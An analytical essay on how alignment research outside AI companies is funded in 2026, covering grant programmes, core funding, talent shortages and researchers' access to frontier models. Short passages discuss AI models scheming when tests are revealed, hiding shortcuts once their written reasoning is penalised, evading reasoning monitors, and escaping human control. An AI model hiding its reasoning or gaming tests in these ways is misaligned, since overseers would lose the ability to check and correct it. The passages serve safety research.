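The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in 2025 as an investigator-led competition. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The projects range from cryptography and the theory of computation to economics and cognitive science. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, and the advisory board includes the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.

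The competition drew more than 800 applications, so about one in 13 succeeded. NIH funded between one in six and one in five applications in 2014, and even with that higher success rate, its reviewers struggled to rank the strong proposals. Some of the 800 were probably weak or off topic, so a good proposal had better odds than one in 13, but the reviewers must still have turned away work they liked.

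The average grant was about £450,000. If each of Brandt's ten people costs £100,000 a year including overheads, the largest grant would fund her laboratory for one year, and an average one for less than six months. The grants therefore suit projects in laboratories that already have other income. Grant holders can also receive computing time and advice from AISI's alignment researchers, which is more help than an ordinary NSF grant provides.

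Companies paid for part of this public competition. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also contributed. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant doesn't influence the selection and only lets AISI fund more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed.

OpenAI also explains why a company would pay outsiders. Its own researchers have the advantage in work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, while outsiders are better placed to try theoretical and exploratory ideas that fit no company's plans. The outsiders' work would matter most if the methods companies rely on now stopped working as AI improved. This is a good argument for a public research base, and more persuasive coming from a company whose methods might fail. But a fund that gets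 a fifth of its money from one company would shrink if that company lost interest, even if the company had no part in choosing the grants.

It isn't clear that the Alignment Project will continue, so a professor who used a first grant to take on a doctoral student can't count on a second. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised that a second round would open that summer. The project's website later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to run other academic grant programmes. Several of the people who ran the Alignment Project, including AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, have meanwhile left to found Resolution, though their departure may be unrelated to the change of plan.

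AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI security. Researchers send a short expression of interest, and an AISI staff member helps shortlisted applicants improve their full proposals. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the whole process should take about ten weeks. AISI then pays monthly in arrears, provided the team reports on its milestones. Researchers choose the question, but the payment terms look more like DARPA's than the NSF's. A three-person non-profit may find it harder than a large university to wait a month for its money.

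AISI has also funded 20 projects on "systemic" safety, meaning how well hospitals, banks and power grids would cope with AI failures, but little of that work is alignment research.

Canada funds alignment research partly through the Alignment Project, whose backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, which supported neural network research when few other funders wanted to. Australia's AI safety institute is also a member of the coalition. Pooling money saves each government from recruiting its own reviewers in a small field, but it also means that one set of reviewers decides for several countries.

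Philanthropists give out far more in project grants than governments do. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a regularly updated list, reports that Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants worth $400 million in 2025, an average of about $1.8 million each. The funder accepts general applications and also invites proposals on particular topics. Its grants cover policy and training as well as research, and some probably support whole organisations instead of single projects.

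### AI Forge

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, "AI control systems" and robustness to adversaries. In response, DARPA and the NSF developed the AI Forge programme with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small Commerce Department body that works on AI testing and standards. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight frontier companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on a list of challenges, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), which launched the programme in June.

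The list has 15 challenges, five in each of the three strands, and DARPA will revise it every six months. *AI Forge*, DARPA's guide for applicants, justifies the programme on national security grounds. It argues that armed forces need AI systems that work in life-or-death situations and that their operators can understand, and that companies neglect this research because it won't pay off soon. That market failure meets one of Azoulay and colleagues' conditions for using the ARPA model.

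The topics overlap with alignment more than the military language suggests. One challenge is to find which mechanisms inside a model cause its decisions and predict how they will behave under stress. Brandt could submit her existing project under that heading with little rewriting. Another is that automated explanations may be fluent but false, and lead people to trust a system too much. This focus on false explanations improves on DARPA's earlier Explainable AI programme, which measured whether users trusted explanations.

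The ARPA model also needs measurable goals, and most of the challenges don't have them yet, so DARPA is funding work to develop the measures. One challenge in the robustness strand is to create common tests of how well a system resists attack, and another, in the control strand, is to create evaluations that predict how an AI agent will perform in real use. If researchers succeed, later rounds could have proper targets; otherwise, the programme will have the same trouble as Explainable AI.

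DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities to describe what they could do. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, describes the next steps in *About AI Forge*. Riverside Research, a non-profit, collects short proposals and passes them to a Governing Council, which invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day and then picks the winners. Each winner has 12 months to do the work before demonstrating the results to the council.

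*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* reproduces a letter in which the programme manager, Matthew Marge, told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. But the cap for the first cycle was $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads but not computing, which teams request separately. DARPA expects to make several awards a year.

The eligibility rules allow only American universities and military academies to lead a project, and the lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident who spends at least a fifth of their time on it. Each university may submit only one proposal per cycle, so colleagues with separate proposals must first compete with each other. The limit spreads chances widely, but it turns away good second proposals from the strongest universities. In the 1960s, ARPA's computing office instead concentrated its funding on a few strong institutions.

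AI Forge is a mission agency programme, but it lacks some of what made the ARPA model distinctive. Companies and agencies agreed on the topics and a council selects the projects, whereas Licklider chose both himself. A committee that includes the eventual users will probably avoid useless topics, but it is less likely to back an idea that only one person believes in. AI Forge's twelve-month projects are also much shorter than a typical DARPA programme, and a team may spend the first few months hiring.

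In late August 2026 AI Forge's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or results. New calls should come about every six months, and unsuccessful teams can submit revised ideas if the topics still fit. Winners should release their work under a permissive open-source licence, so any results ought to add to the public research base, whatever the military does with them.

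The NSF describes its role as connecting universities with frontier AI companies and with the needs of the intelligence agencies. That role is closer to the applied agency Senator Kilgore wanted in the 1940s than to the NSF's usual grantmaking.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is Britain's nearest equivalent to DARPA. Like DARPA, it appoints people to design programmes and choose projects. The government promised it at least £1 billion in the 2025 spending review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That sum covers all of ARIA's work, which can be in any field of science. ARIA also helps fund the Alignment Project, so it is a mission agency paying for investigator-led grants.

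### Core funding for Resolution and AISI

Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is the clearest case of block funding in alignment. Irving and the other founders had hoped to start with $100 million to $150 million. Coefficient Giving promised $108 million outright and another $52 million depending on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

Those conditions concern growth rather than discoveries, so Resolution can receive the rest of the money without proving a particular theorem by a particular date. This suits a portfolio of ideas that the founders think might all fail. The risk is that an institute can meet a hiring target by lowering its standards.

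At Resolution, a handful of research directors, who report to Irving, will each run an area with substantial control over its direction, culture and hiring. This resembles a Max Planck institute or the early Laboratory of Molecular Biology. Unlike either, Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 people within two years and to spend much of its grant on computing, because the founders want AI systems to do a large share of the research. At 60 people, the full grant comes to about $2.7 million per person.

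Resolution's founders considered joining a frontier company but say they stayed independent for two reasons. They want to be free to warn the public if they find alignment is harder than people think. They also believe the companies' safety teams have settled on too few approaches, most of them experimental. Resolution will publish its work by default, after checking it for dangerous uses. It therefore belongs to the public research base, although its founders expect to cooperate with the companies and may need their permission to use the newest models.

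The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, much less than a DARPA team usually waits. That left little time for a rival group to make its case or for outsiders to examine the plan. Coefficient Giving bet mainly on the founders' records, as Sir Edward Mellanby did when he agreed to support Perutz's group, but it committed much more money, in a field where outsiders find it harder to check progress. A small part of the $108 million will go to alignment researchers elsewhere, so Resolution's directors will also become funders.

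AISI's own budget is another form of core funding. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes AISI as a directorate of the UK's science and technology department, and the 2025 spending review gave it £240 million. Highways Magazine reported that this money is part of a £2 billion AI package running from 2026–27 to 2029–30. Spread evenly over those four years, AISI's share is £60 million a year.

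In October 2026 the government added £120 million, a 50% increase. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the money will pay for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards. The same package included £165 million for using AI against biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic also promised up to £200 million in credits for their models to support the new biosecurity laboratory. The maximum face value of those credits is more than seven times the first round of the Alignment Project, though providing them costs the companies less than face value.

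A government institute with several years of money and more than 100 technical staff can plan in ways that a grant holder can't. It is also much less independent than the Laboratory of Molecular Biology, because ministers can change its job. In 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, to emphasise crime and national security. Testing models before release is urgent and takes up much of the staff's time. AISI has also lost leading members of its alignment team to Resolution, so it would be a mistake to count most of the £120 million as new money for alignment.

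### The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's shareholders

Philanthropic funding was already growing quickly before these awards. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new researchers in 2024, and announces the launch of Project Tailwind, a scheme to encourage more ambitious new organisations. For 2026, the funder bulletin forecasts $1 billion for AI safety from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors (up from $60 million in 2025), and $100 million from Macroscopic, another funder (up from $30 million).

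The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026. The bulletin lists two staff working on AI safety there, compared with 70 at Coefficient Giving. Two people can't read hundreds of $500,000 proposals. Unless the foundation hires quickly, it will have to make a few very large grants or pass its money to other funders.

Anthropic's shareholders could eventually give much more. The company went public on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If employees and early investors gave away shares worth 1 per cent of that, they would give $17.5 billion, ten times what the four philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026. This figure illustrates the scale and isn't a forecast. The share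 price has swung widely since the flotation, people who held shares before a flotation usually have to wait some months to sell, and many of them will prefer other causes.

Money from either source would raise a question about independence. If an institute reported that Anthropic's newest model was unsafe, it might lower the value of its donors' shares. Donors could accept that, and a gift already made is hard to take back. The greater danger comes when funding is up for renewal, as RAND's quarrel with the Air Force showed.

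### How much is there in total?

Nobody publishes total funding for alignment research outside the companies, but the main programmes allow a rough estimate for 2026. The philanthropic figures cover all AI safety work. British sums are converted to dollars at about $1.34 to the pound, the rate used for the extra £120 million in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

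| Funder or programme | Estimate for 2026, in millions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | Expected giving, including Resolution |
| Longview Philanthropy | 350 | Expected giving |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | Expected giving |
| Macroscopic | 100 | Expected giving |
| AISI's own budget | 80 | A quarter of £240 million |
| Alignment Project | 36 | The whole first round |
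| AI Forge | 15 | Ten awards at the first-cycle cap |
| Total | About 1,830 | |

The same four philanthropic funders gave $490 million in 2025, so the estimate assumes that they more than triple their giving in a year. Some of the 2026 figures are hopes, and a funder can commit money much faster than researchers can spend it. Resolution, for instance, won't use its $160 million within the year. Some rows also overlap, because one philanthropic funder sometimes pays another and AISI's budget covers part of the Alignment Project. However, the table also understates funding by leaving out smaller donors and most governments.

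The share that pays for alignment and interpretability is harder to estimate. The rest goes to policy work, security, testing for dangerous abilities, and courses and fellowships. If the share is between a third and two-thirds, funding for alignment and interpretability totals between $0.6 billion and $1.2 billion. That range is a guess, but even the lower end is many times what the British and American governments are spending on the programmes in the table.

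This is hard to compare with company spending because frontier companies don't generally publish what they spend on alignment. OpenAI describes its own investment as heavy but gives no figure. The available figures measure other things. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission, the US programme for using AI in science, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026). That exceeds the estimate for all AI safety funding outside the companies, although credits are not cash. Anthropic's flotation raised about $81 billion, some 44 times the estimate.

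By these comparisons, the public research base is small next to the industry whose products it studies, but it may not be smaller than the companies' alignment teams. Several hundred million dollars a year could support a respectable field, about as large as cancer virology in the 1970s even after adjusting for inflation.

### Which model is scarce?

| Programme | Closest model | Size of award | Who chooses the question? | Who selects? |
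|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Investigator-led grant | £50,000 to £1 million | The applicant, within broad topics | AISI, after expert review |
| Challenge Fund | Investigator-led grant, with milestones | £50,000 to £200,000 | The applicant, within AISI's priorities | AISI |
| AI Forge | Mission agency | Up to $1.5 million for 12 months | Agencies and companies set the challenges | A Governing Council |
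| Resolution | Block grant | $108 million, plus $52 million on conditions | The research directors | Coefficient Giving |
| AISI's own research | Block funding inside government | £240 million over four years, plus £120 million | AISI, within its remit | Ministers |

Closely managed mission funding is the scarcest kind in dollar terms. AI Forge might spend $15 million in a year, and even there no programme manager has as much freedom as one at ARPA-E. The shortage matters most for robustness, where a manager could set clear targets. In interpretability or theory, the history of Explainable AI suggests that a tightly run programme could easily do more harm than good.

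Licklider's looser kind of mission funding is less rare than it appears from the table, because Coefficient Giving funded Resolution in much the same way. But Licklider's office had its own scientific vision, while Coefficient Giving left the vision to the people it funded.

Most of the visible block funding, though it looks plentiful, goes to two organisations, and a university laboratory can't get any from the public programmes in the table. Brandt could apply for a project grant that might not be renewed, compete for 12 months of AI Forge money, or leave the university to work for Resolution. Nobody in government is offering her the modest income that Perutz had for many years to pursue one question. If the Japanese findings on assistant professors hold in alignment research, young academics with unusual ideas lose most. Resolution also says it doesn't plan to recruit or train them until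 they have more experience.

Governments therefore provide hardly any of the long-term core funding for several independent groups that the historical cases favour for poorly specified problems. Philanthropists provide some, since part of Coefficient Giving's other grants must go to general support for non-profits, but they rarely have to explain why they don't renew a grant.

The shortage of independent funders is just as serious. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the estimated total. It has been attracting other donors, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million that year from sources other than Good Ventures, the foundation that has provided most of its money. This protects grant holders if Good Ventures changes its mind, but it doesn't help a researcher whose idea Coefficient Giving's staff dislike, because the same staff advise the new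 donors. The dissenting scientists in Project Hindsight's sample could find other funders, but an alignment theorist with an unpopular approach has few other funders that could pay for a whole institute.

More money from Longview or the OpenAI Foundation would help only if their staff form their own opinions about what is worth funding. If they rely on Coefficient Giving's judgement to save time, the field will have more money but still depend on one funder's opinion. Resolution has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since it depends entirely on one funder. Its founders intend to look for others once they have results to show, whereas RAND did so only after it had fallen out with the Air Force.

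## How quickly can money become alignment research?

Philanthropic funders expected to give more than three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025, but the number of people who can lead an alignment team can't grow that fast. Coefficient Giving committed its money to Resolution in six weeks, but a grant becomes research only when a competent person starts work, and that person has to come from another subject, another employer or several years of training.

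If ten new institutes each need a director and only eight people could do the job, more money can change which two institutes go without and how much the directors earn, but there will still be only eight directors.

### The price of changing a scientist's subject

NIH lets most scientists propose their own topics, but it also sets aside money for research on particular subjects and issues calls for applications. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) used these calls to measure how reluctant scientists are to change topics. Myers compared the wording of each call with that of scientists' earlier papers, then looked at who applied.

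A fourfold increase in expected funding was needed to move a scientist by one standard deviation on this scale of similarity, which is a small move. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between going on to a dengue vaccine in monkeys and going on to a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. In an earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers put the cost at an extra $1 million a year.

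An applicant's expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. The Alignment Project had £27 million for more than 800 applicants, so expected funding averaged about £34,000, which is a weak reason for a cryptographer to leave a subject she knows. Quadrupling the number of grants would cost the same as quadrupling their size and raise expected funding by as much, but it would bring in more people.

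NIH staff told Myers that they used the calls to fill gaps, so scientists had often already passed over the topics. Alignment may attract researchers more easily. Biomedical researchers also need instruments that often cost more than $100,000 each, whereas a machine learning researcher who takes up interpretability can keep the same software and much of the same hardware. But a cryptographer who takes up alignment makes a much bigger change of field than the virologist.

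Scientists may also not stay in a new field. According to a summary of the working paper by ACSH, an American advocacy group, winners of the targeted grants published 16 to 24 per cent more, and many went back to their old subjects when the money ended. Myers's published version is more favourable to the calls, and suggests that they attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

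### Why doubling a budget can make grants scarcer

Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 and then largely stopped increasing it. Despite the doubling, the success rate for project grants fell from about 30 per cent in 1998 to 18 per cent in 2014.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose an agency spends 100 units a year on four-year grants that each cost 1 unit a year. It has 100 grants running, and 25 end each year, so it can award 25 new ones. Its budget then rises by 20 units a year for five years and stays at 200.

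| Year | Budget | Owed to earlier grants | Left for new grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 1 | 120 | 75 | 45 |
| 2 | 140 | 95 | 45 |
| 3 | 160 | 115 | 45 |
| 4 | 180 | 135 | 45 |
| 5 | 200 | 135 | 65 |
| 6 | 200 | 155 | 45 |

In year 6 the agency has as much money as in year 5 but awards 31 per cent fewer new grants. If 260 people applied in year 5, one in four succeeded, the same rate as before the rise. If the same number apply in year 6, only 17 per cent succeed. But more people will apply, because laboratories hired students and junior researchers while the budget was growing, and some of them now want grants of their own. Rising salaries and prices further reduce the number of grants the agency can fund.

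Laboratories have little protection against this. Tham (2020) studied NIH-funded laboratories whose renewals arrived late. In an average month over the two years around the delay, they cut spending by more than 20 per cent, and at the worst point by more than 90 per cent, mostly by spending less on staff. Other grants reduced the cuts, but an alignment group that depends on Coefficient Giving may have none.

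Turner and Chubin (2020) argue that as laboratories grew, senior scientists felt responsible for keeping them running and retaining key staff, so grants "became ends rather than means". If alignment funding triples in 2026 and then levels off, groups that hired in the first year will face the same pressure a few years later, when their grants end at the same time and they need new ones to keep their staff.

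### The shortage of people who can lead

Established alignment researchers probably number in the hundreds, though the count depends on who qualifies. O'Brien and colleagues found 515 people to invite to their expert survey, which covered all technical work on AI reliability and security.

The rough estimate for alignment and interpretability funding in 2026 was $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, that would pay for 1,200 to 2,400 full-time researchers. Many of them would have to be newcomers.

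Newcomers need to learn from experienced researchers. Fellowship programmes such as MATS give them a mentor for a few months, which may be enough for a first paper but is hardly enough to learn how to choose problems for a team. Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers to found teams is one of the bottlenecks to spending money in the field, and that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. Its hiring from AISI, for example, did not increase the number of people who could lead a team.

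Computer science gives an idea of how fast a popular, well-funded subject can grow. The number of computer science doctorates from American universities doubled about every five years between 1966 and 1995.

Pay also limits recruitment. An October 2026 study compared AI models with human experts, many of whom had recently been at leading companies or universities. The experts cost $119 an hour, or about $240,000 for a full year. Frontier companies generally pay senior researchers more, partly in shares.

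Suppose the public research base has 150 people who can lead a team, and a funder wants 300. It could try to redirect 150 established scientists from neighbouring subjects. If a fourfold increase means an extra $1 million a year, the ordinary level is about $330,000 and the new one about $1.33 million. For 150 scientists that comes to

150 × $1.33 million ≈ $200 million a year,

of which $150 million is the premium for changing direction. Myers's data come from the 2000s, so the price would be higher now.

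Or the funder could train its leaders. If each of the present 150 supervises two people for four years, at $150,000 a year each, and half of the trainees become good enough to lead, the cost is

300 × $150,000 × 4 = $180 million in total,

and the new leaders then need only ordinary grants. Over the same four years, the premium for the redirected scientists would cost $600 million. The extra $420 million buys leaders four years sooner.

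Philanthropists could afford either plan in 2026. The assumptions about people are less certain than the cost estimates. A distinguished cryptographer may turn out to have poor judgement about AI, and some supervisors will leave for a company before their trainees are ready. The training plan also takes up a lot of the existing leaders' research time.

### New names for old projects

Researchers can respond to new funding by relabeling the work they already do. A group that studies whether image classifiers cope with blurred photographs can call the same work "AI safety". Brandt could do the same when she applies to AI Forge, and some managers of military research relabeled work after the Mansfield Amendment.

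Targeted money goes mainly to scientists who already work on similar subjects. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that NIH's calls mainly attracted scientists whose past work was close to the subject. Being in the closest 1 per cent had roughly 100 times the effect on attracting a scientist as being at the 80th percentile.

Funding a renamed project can still be worthwhile. If Brandt's old project was good alignment research, paying for it produces more good research. But a funder that counts renamed projects as growth will believe that 60 new groups are working on alignment when perhaps 20 are.

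Comparing an applicant's proposal with earlier papers could help, but automated comparisons of vocabulary, like Myers's method, can easily give misleading results here. An applicant who replaces every "accuracy" with "alignment" will seem to have changed topic more than they have. Reviewers would do better to compare the experiments and ask what the applicant would stop doing if funded.

### Do government grants lower standards?

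Some people in the alignment field would prefer that governments not fund it. They say groups that took money from the NSF and similar agencies regretted it because the conditions distorted their research. They think public funding sent nanotechnology off course by attracting people who wanted the money more than the results. They also argue that philanthropists already give so much that a public programme would add little.

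The last point is partly right, since the Alignment Project, AI Forge and AISI's own budget made up about 7 per cent of the estimated total for 2026. But even a modest public programme gives researchers somewhere else to apply if Coefficient Giving turns them down. Public grants also reach professors and doctoral students who would not leave a university for a non-profit.

The complaints about burdens are credible, but they apply more to AI Forge, which limits each university to one proposal, than to AISI's quick Challenge Fund. Nobody seems to have compared the work of alignment groups with and without government money, and satisfied grantees have less reason to talk about their grants.

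Standards are likely to fall when money grows faster than the supply of good proposals. The Alignment Project rejected the great majority of its applications, which suggests that it hadn't reached that point. The history of computing is also mildly reassuring, because the NSF's broad support for university departments did no obvious harm to the few outstanding groups that ARPA funded. The cancer virus programme is more of a warning, because its contractors judged one another.

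### What happens when AI does the research

All these estimates are based on people doing the work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

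Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times. Other analyses of the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Outsiders can't retrace the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

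Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI's share is below half. His argument matters to anyone funding research outside the companies. Researchers need computing to test their ideas, and computing is useless without ideas to test, so a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

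labour^0.55 × computing^0.45.

If AI agents make the labour of Brandt's laboratory four times as productive and her computing stays the same, she makes about 2.1 times as much progress (4^0.55). If her computing also quadruples, she makes 4 times as much. The formula describes work on AI software. A theorist needs fewer experiments, but the theorist's AI agents also run on computing that somebody has to pay for.

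More code doesn't produce proportionally more research, either. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code is as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the October comparison with human experts, tested a harder part of the job, deciding which experiment to run next. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, a person or a model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach a given score. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025, the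 efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months.

The quality of the models' final results, ignoring the computing they used, had doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. All eight problems came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn retested two models on four of the problems with the scoring hidden, the models' efficiency fell by half or slightly more. With only four problems, that drop could be chance, but it is in the expected direction, and much alignment research has no score.

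None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, and the human experts didn't invent anything either. Forty hours on one graphics chip may be too little for anyone to do so. The experts were better than the AI models at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, which one leading model rarely did.

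The test didn't cover choosing the problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing that by comparing more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with the research people later did in the same areas. The agents could find the broad directions but were much worse at turning them into the specific approaches people pursued. Using up to 17 times as many agents didn't close the gap. Agreement with other researchers is an imperfect measure of whether an idea is right, particularly in a field whose researchers may be wrong, but the result suggests that a funder can't get a wide variety of good ideas just by running more copies of an agent.

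### Checking becomes the scarce resource

Say a project takes Brandt 100 hours, 20 of which she spends checking the results. If AI does the other 80 hours, she can finish five projects in the time one used to take. Cheaper or faster agents won't let her finish more than that, because she already spends all her time checking. She can speed up only by checking faster or less carefully.

She may well need more than 20 hours, since she didn't do the work herself. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect mistakes in AI-generated research to be harder to find than mistakes in human research, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. Some will be errors that no person would make. For instance, an agent might put a test for secret scheming in a file called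 "scheming_test", which would reveal the test to the model being tested.

Research on making AI more capable has less of this problem, because a benchmark soon shows whether a new method works. In alignment, researchers have to judge whether a result on a weaker model or in a staged test applies to a system they haven't released. Bowkis and colleagues think people judge such questions badly, and that physicists with similar weaknesses made progress only because later experiments exposed their mistakes. A company that wrongly concludes a dangerous system is safe may not have the chance to correct its mistake with a later experiment.

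A group of papers that are each probably correct can also mislead. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the same AI model wrote all ten and they rely on one assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least one in ten. A reviewer who checks the papers one at a time might never notice that they share the assumption.

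Bowkis and colleagues compare the people who supervise such a programme to a funding body judging the results of its grants. The comparison is uncomfortable because NIH's scores poorly predicted which good proposals would do best. They suggest testing supervisors on finished research whose answers are known, having one team hide errors for another to find, and asking AI systems to condense a large body of work into a few results that people can examine properly. Resolution, founded by Bowkis's co-author Geoffrey Irving, plans to use proofs and experiments to catch mistakes in its automated research.

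Funders should therefore expect to pay for more computing, fewer hours of routine research, and more people who can tell when a plausible result is wrong. Those people are largely the same experienced people who are already scarce.

### Is ten-year funding still worth promising?

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the evidence suggests that AI could be improving itself without people in less than a year. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its middle estimate for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation. Even so, a funder in December 2026 has to take seriously the chance that highly capable systems will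 arrive before a new doctoral student graduates.

Speed also affects the balance between alignment and the rest of AI research. If companies work twice as fast, they build in two years the systems that would otherwise have taken four. An alignment group that works only 1.2 times as fast with AI gets 2.4 years' worth of work done by then, instead of four.

Short timelines weaken the case for research as slow as Perutz's work on haemoglobin. They also weaken the case for training new research leaders, but less than one might expect. The training plan cost $1.2 million per leader. If there is an even chance that a new leader will arrive too late, the expected cost of each one who arrives in time is $2.4 million. That is still less than the $4 million in premiums alone needed to redirect an established scientist for four years, though the established scientist can start much sooner.

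Ten-year funding also persuades people to move into alignment, and short timelines don't change that. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, gave up a permanent university post to work on alignment, and few professors will do that for a 12-month grant. Guaranteeing 150 people a salary of $240,000 for ten years would cost $360 million, or $36 million a year. If powerful AI arrives in 2029 and makes their work unnecessary, the funder will have wasted some of that money, but if it arrives in 2036, the funder will still have its researchers.

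Fixing the rest of the budget for ten years would be a mistake. The efficiency of AI researchers can double in three months, so nobody can say in 2026 how much a laboratory should spend on staff and computing in 2028. A block grant lets a director such as Brandt move money between the two as the tools change, whereas a project grant with an itemised budget makes her ask permission, and the sum may be wrong again by the time she gets it.

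## Can public researchers study frontier models independently of the companies?

A budget can pay for staff and computing without giving researchers access to the models they need to study. Perutz got his first haemoglobin crystals from a physiologist, and any laboratory with horse blood could have made more. But the most capable AI models belong to a few companies, which decide who may look inside them. To find out whether a new model's explanations match its computations, Brandt needs the owner's permission as well as a grant.

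She also needs a lot of computing. If her experiments run on 64 advanced chips all year, they will use about 560,000 chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost $1.4 million, roughly as much as employing all ten people in her laboratory.

A company that shares a model with an outside researcher also has to trust the researcher's security. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it anywhere and strip out its safeguards, and the company can't get it back. Attackers already target outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. METR routinely handles company secrets and employs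 security consultants, so a university department would probably have weaker security.

### Which experiments need a company's permission?

Public researchers can study open-weight models, which anyone can download, without anyone's approval. They can record a model's internal activity, change any part of that activity, or retrain the model to lie, and other laboratories can repeat their experiments. But open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, and developers rarely release the training data with them.

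| Experiment | Is an open-weight model enough? | What else does the researcher need? |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model to give false explanations, then test detectors on it | Yes | Computing |
| Find out how corrupted training data creates hidden behaviour | Yes | Preferably a model whose training data are public |
| Test debate with a weak judge | Mostly | Customer access to stronger models |
| Measure how often attacks succeed against a commercial chatbot | No | Customer access and permission to attack |
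| Check whether an interpretability method works on the most capable models | No | Access to those models' internal activity |
| Find out why a new model began to misbehave during training | No | Training records and earlier versions of the model |
| Test whether a company's monitoring catches its own agents | No | Access to the company's internal systems |

DARPA's challenges for AI Forge cover much of this range. One is to explain failures that emerge over a long series of interactions "without access to model internals". Ordinary customer access might be enough for that. The challenge that suits Brandt's project, on what causes a model's decisions, requires someone to examine the model's internals.

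Results from an open-weight model may not carry over to a more capable one. For example, newer models can do more without written reasoning, so a monitor that reads this reasoning might work on an older model but miss most of what a newer one does. Researchers can develop and test a method on open-weight models, but they can't be confident it works on a frontier model until they try it there.

Company disclosures can sometimes replace access. Google accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning during a private training run, so no outsider could have discovered what happened. Now that Google has described it, any group with an open-weight model and some computing power can apply the same penalty on purpose and see whether the model starts hiding its shortcuts.

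Some useful research needs no access to the models. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes using public information, such as conversations that users post online, to look for AI systems that have escaped human control. An observatory it cites has already documented hundreds of incidents this way. The paper acknowledges that many of the most revealing traces, such as companies' logs, are private, and that nobody has tested its methods on a confirmed loss of control.

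### Shared machines

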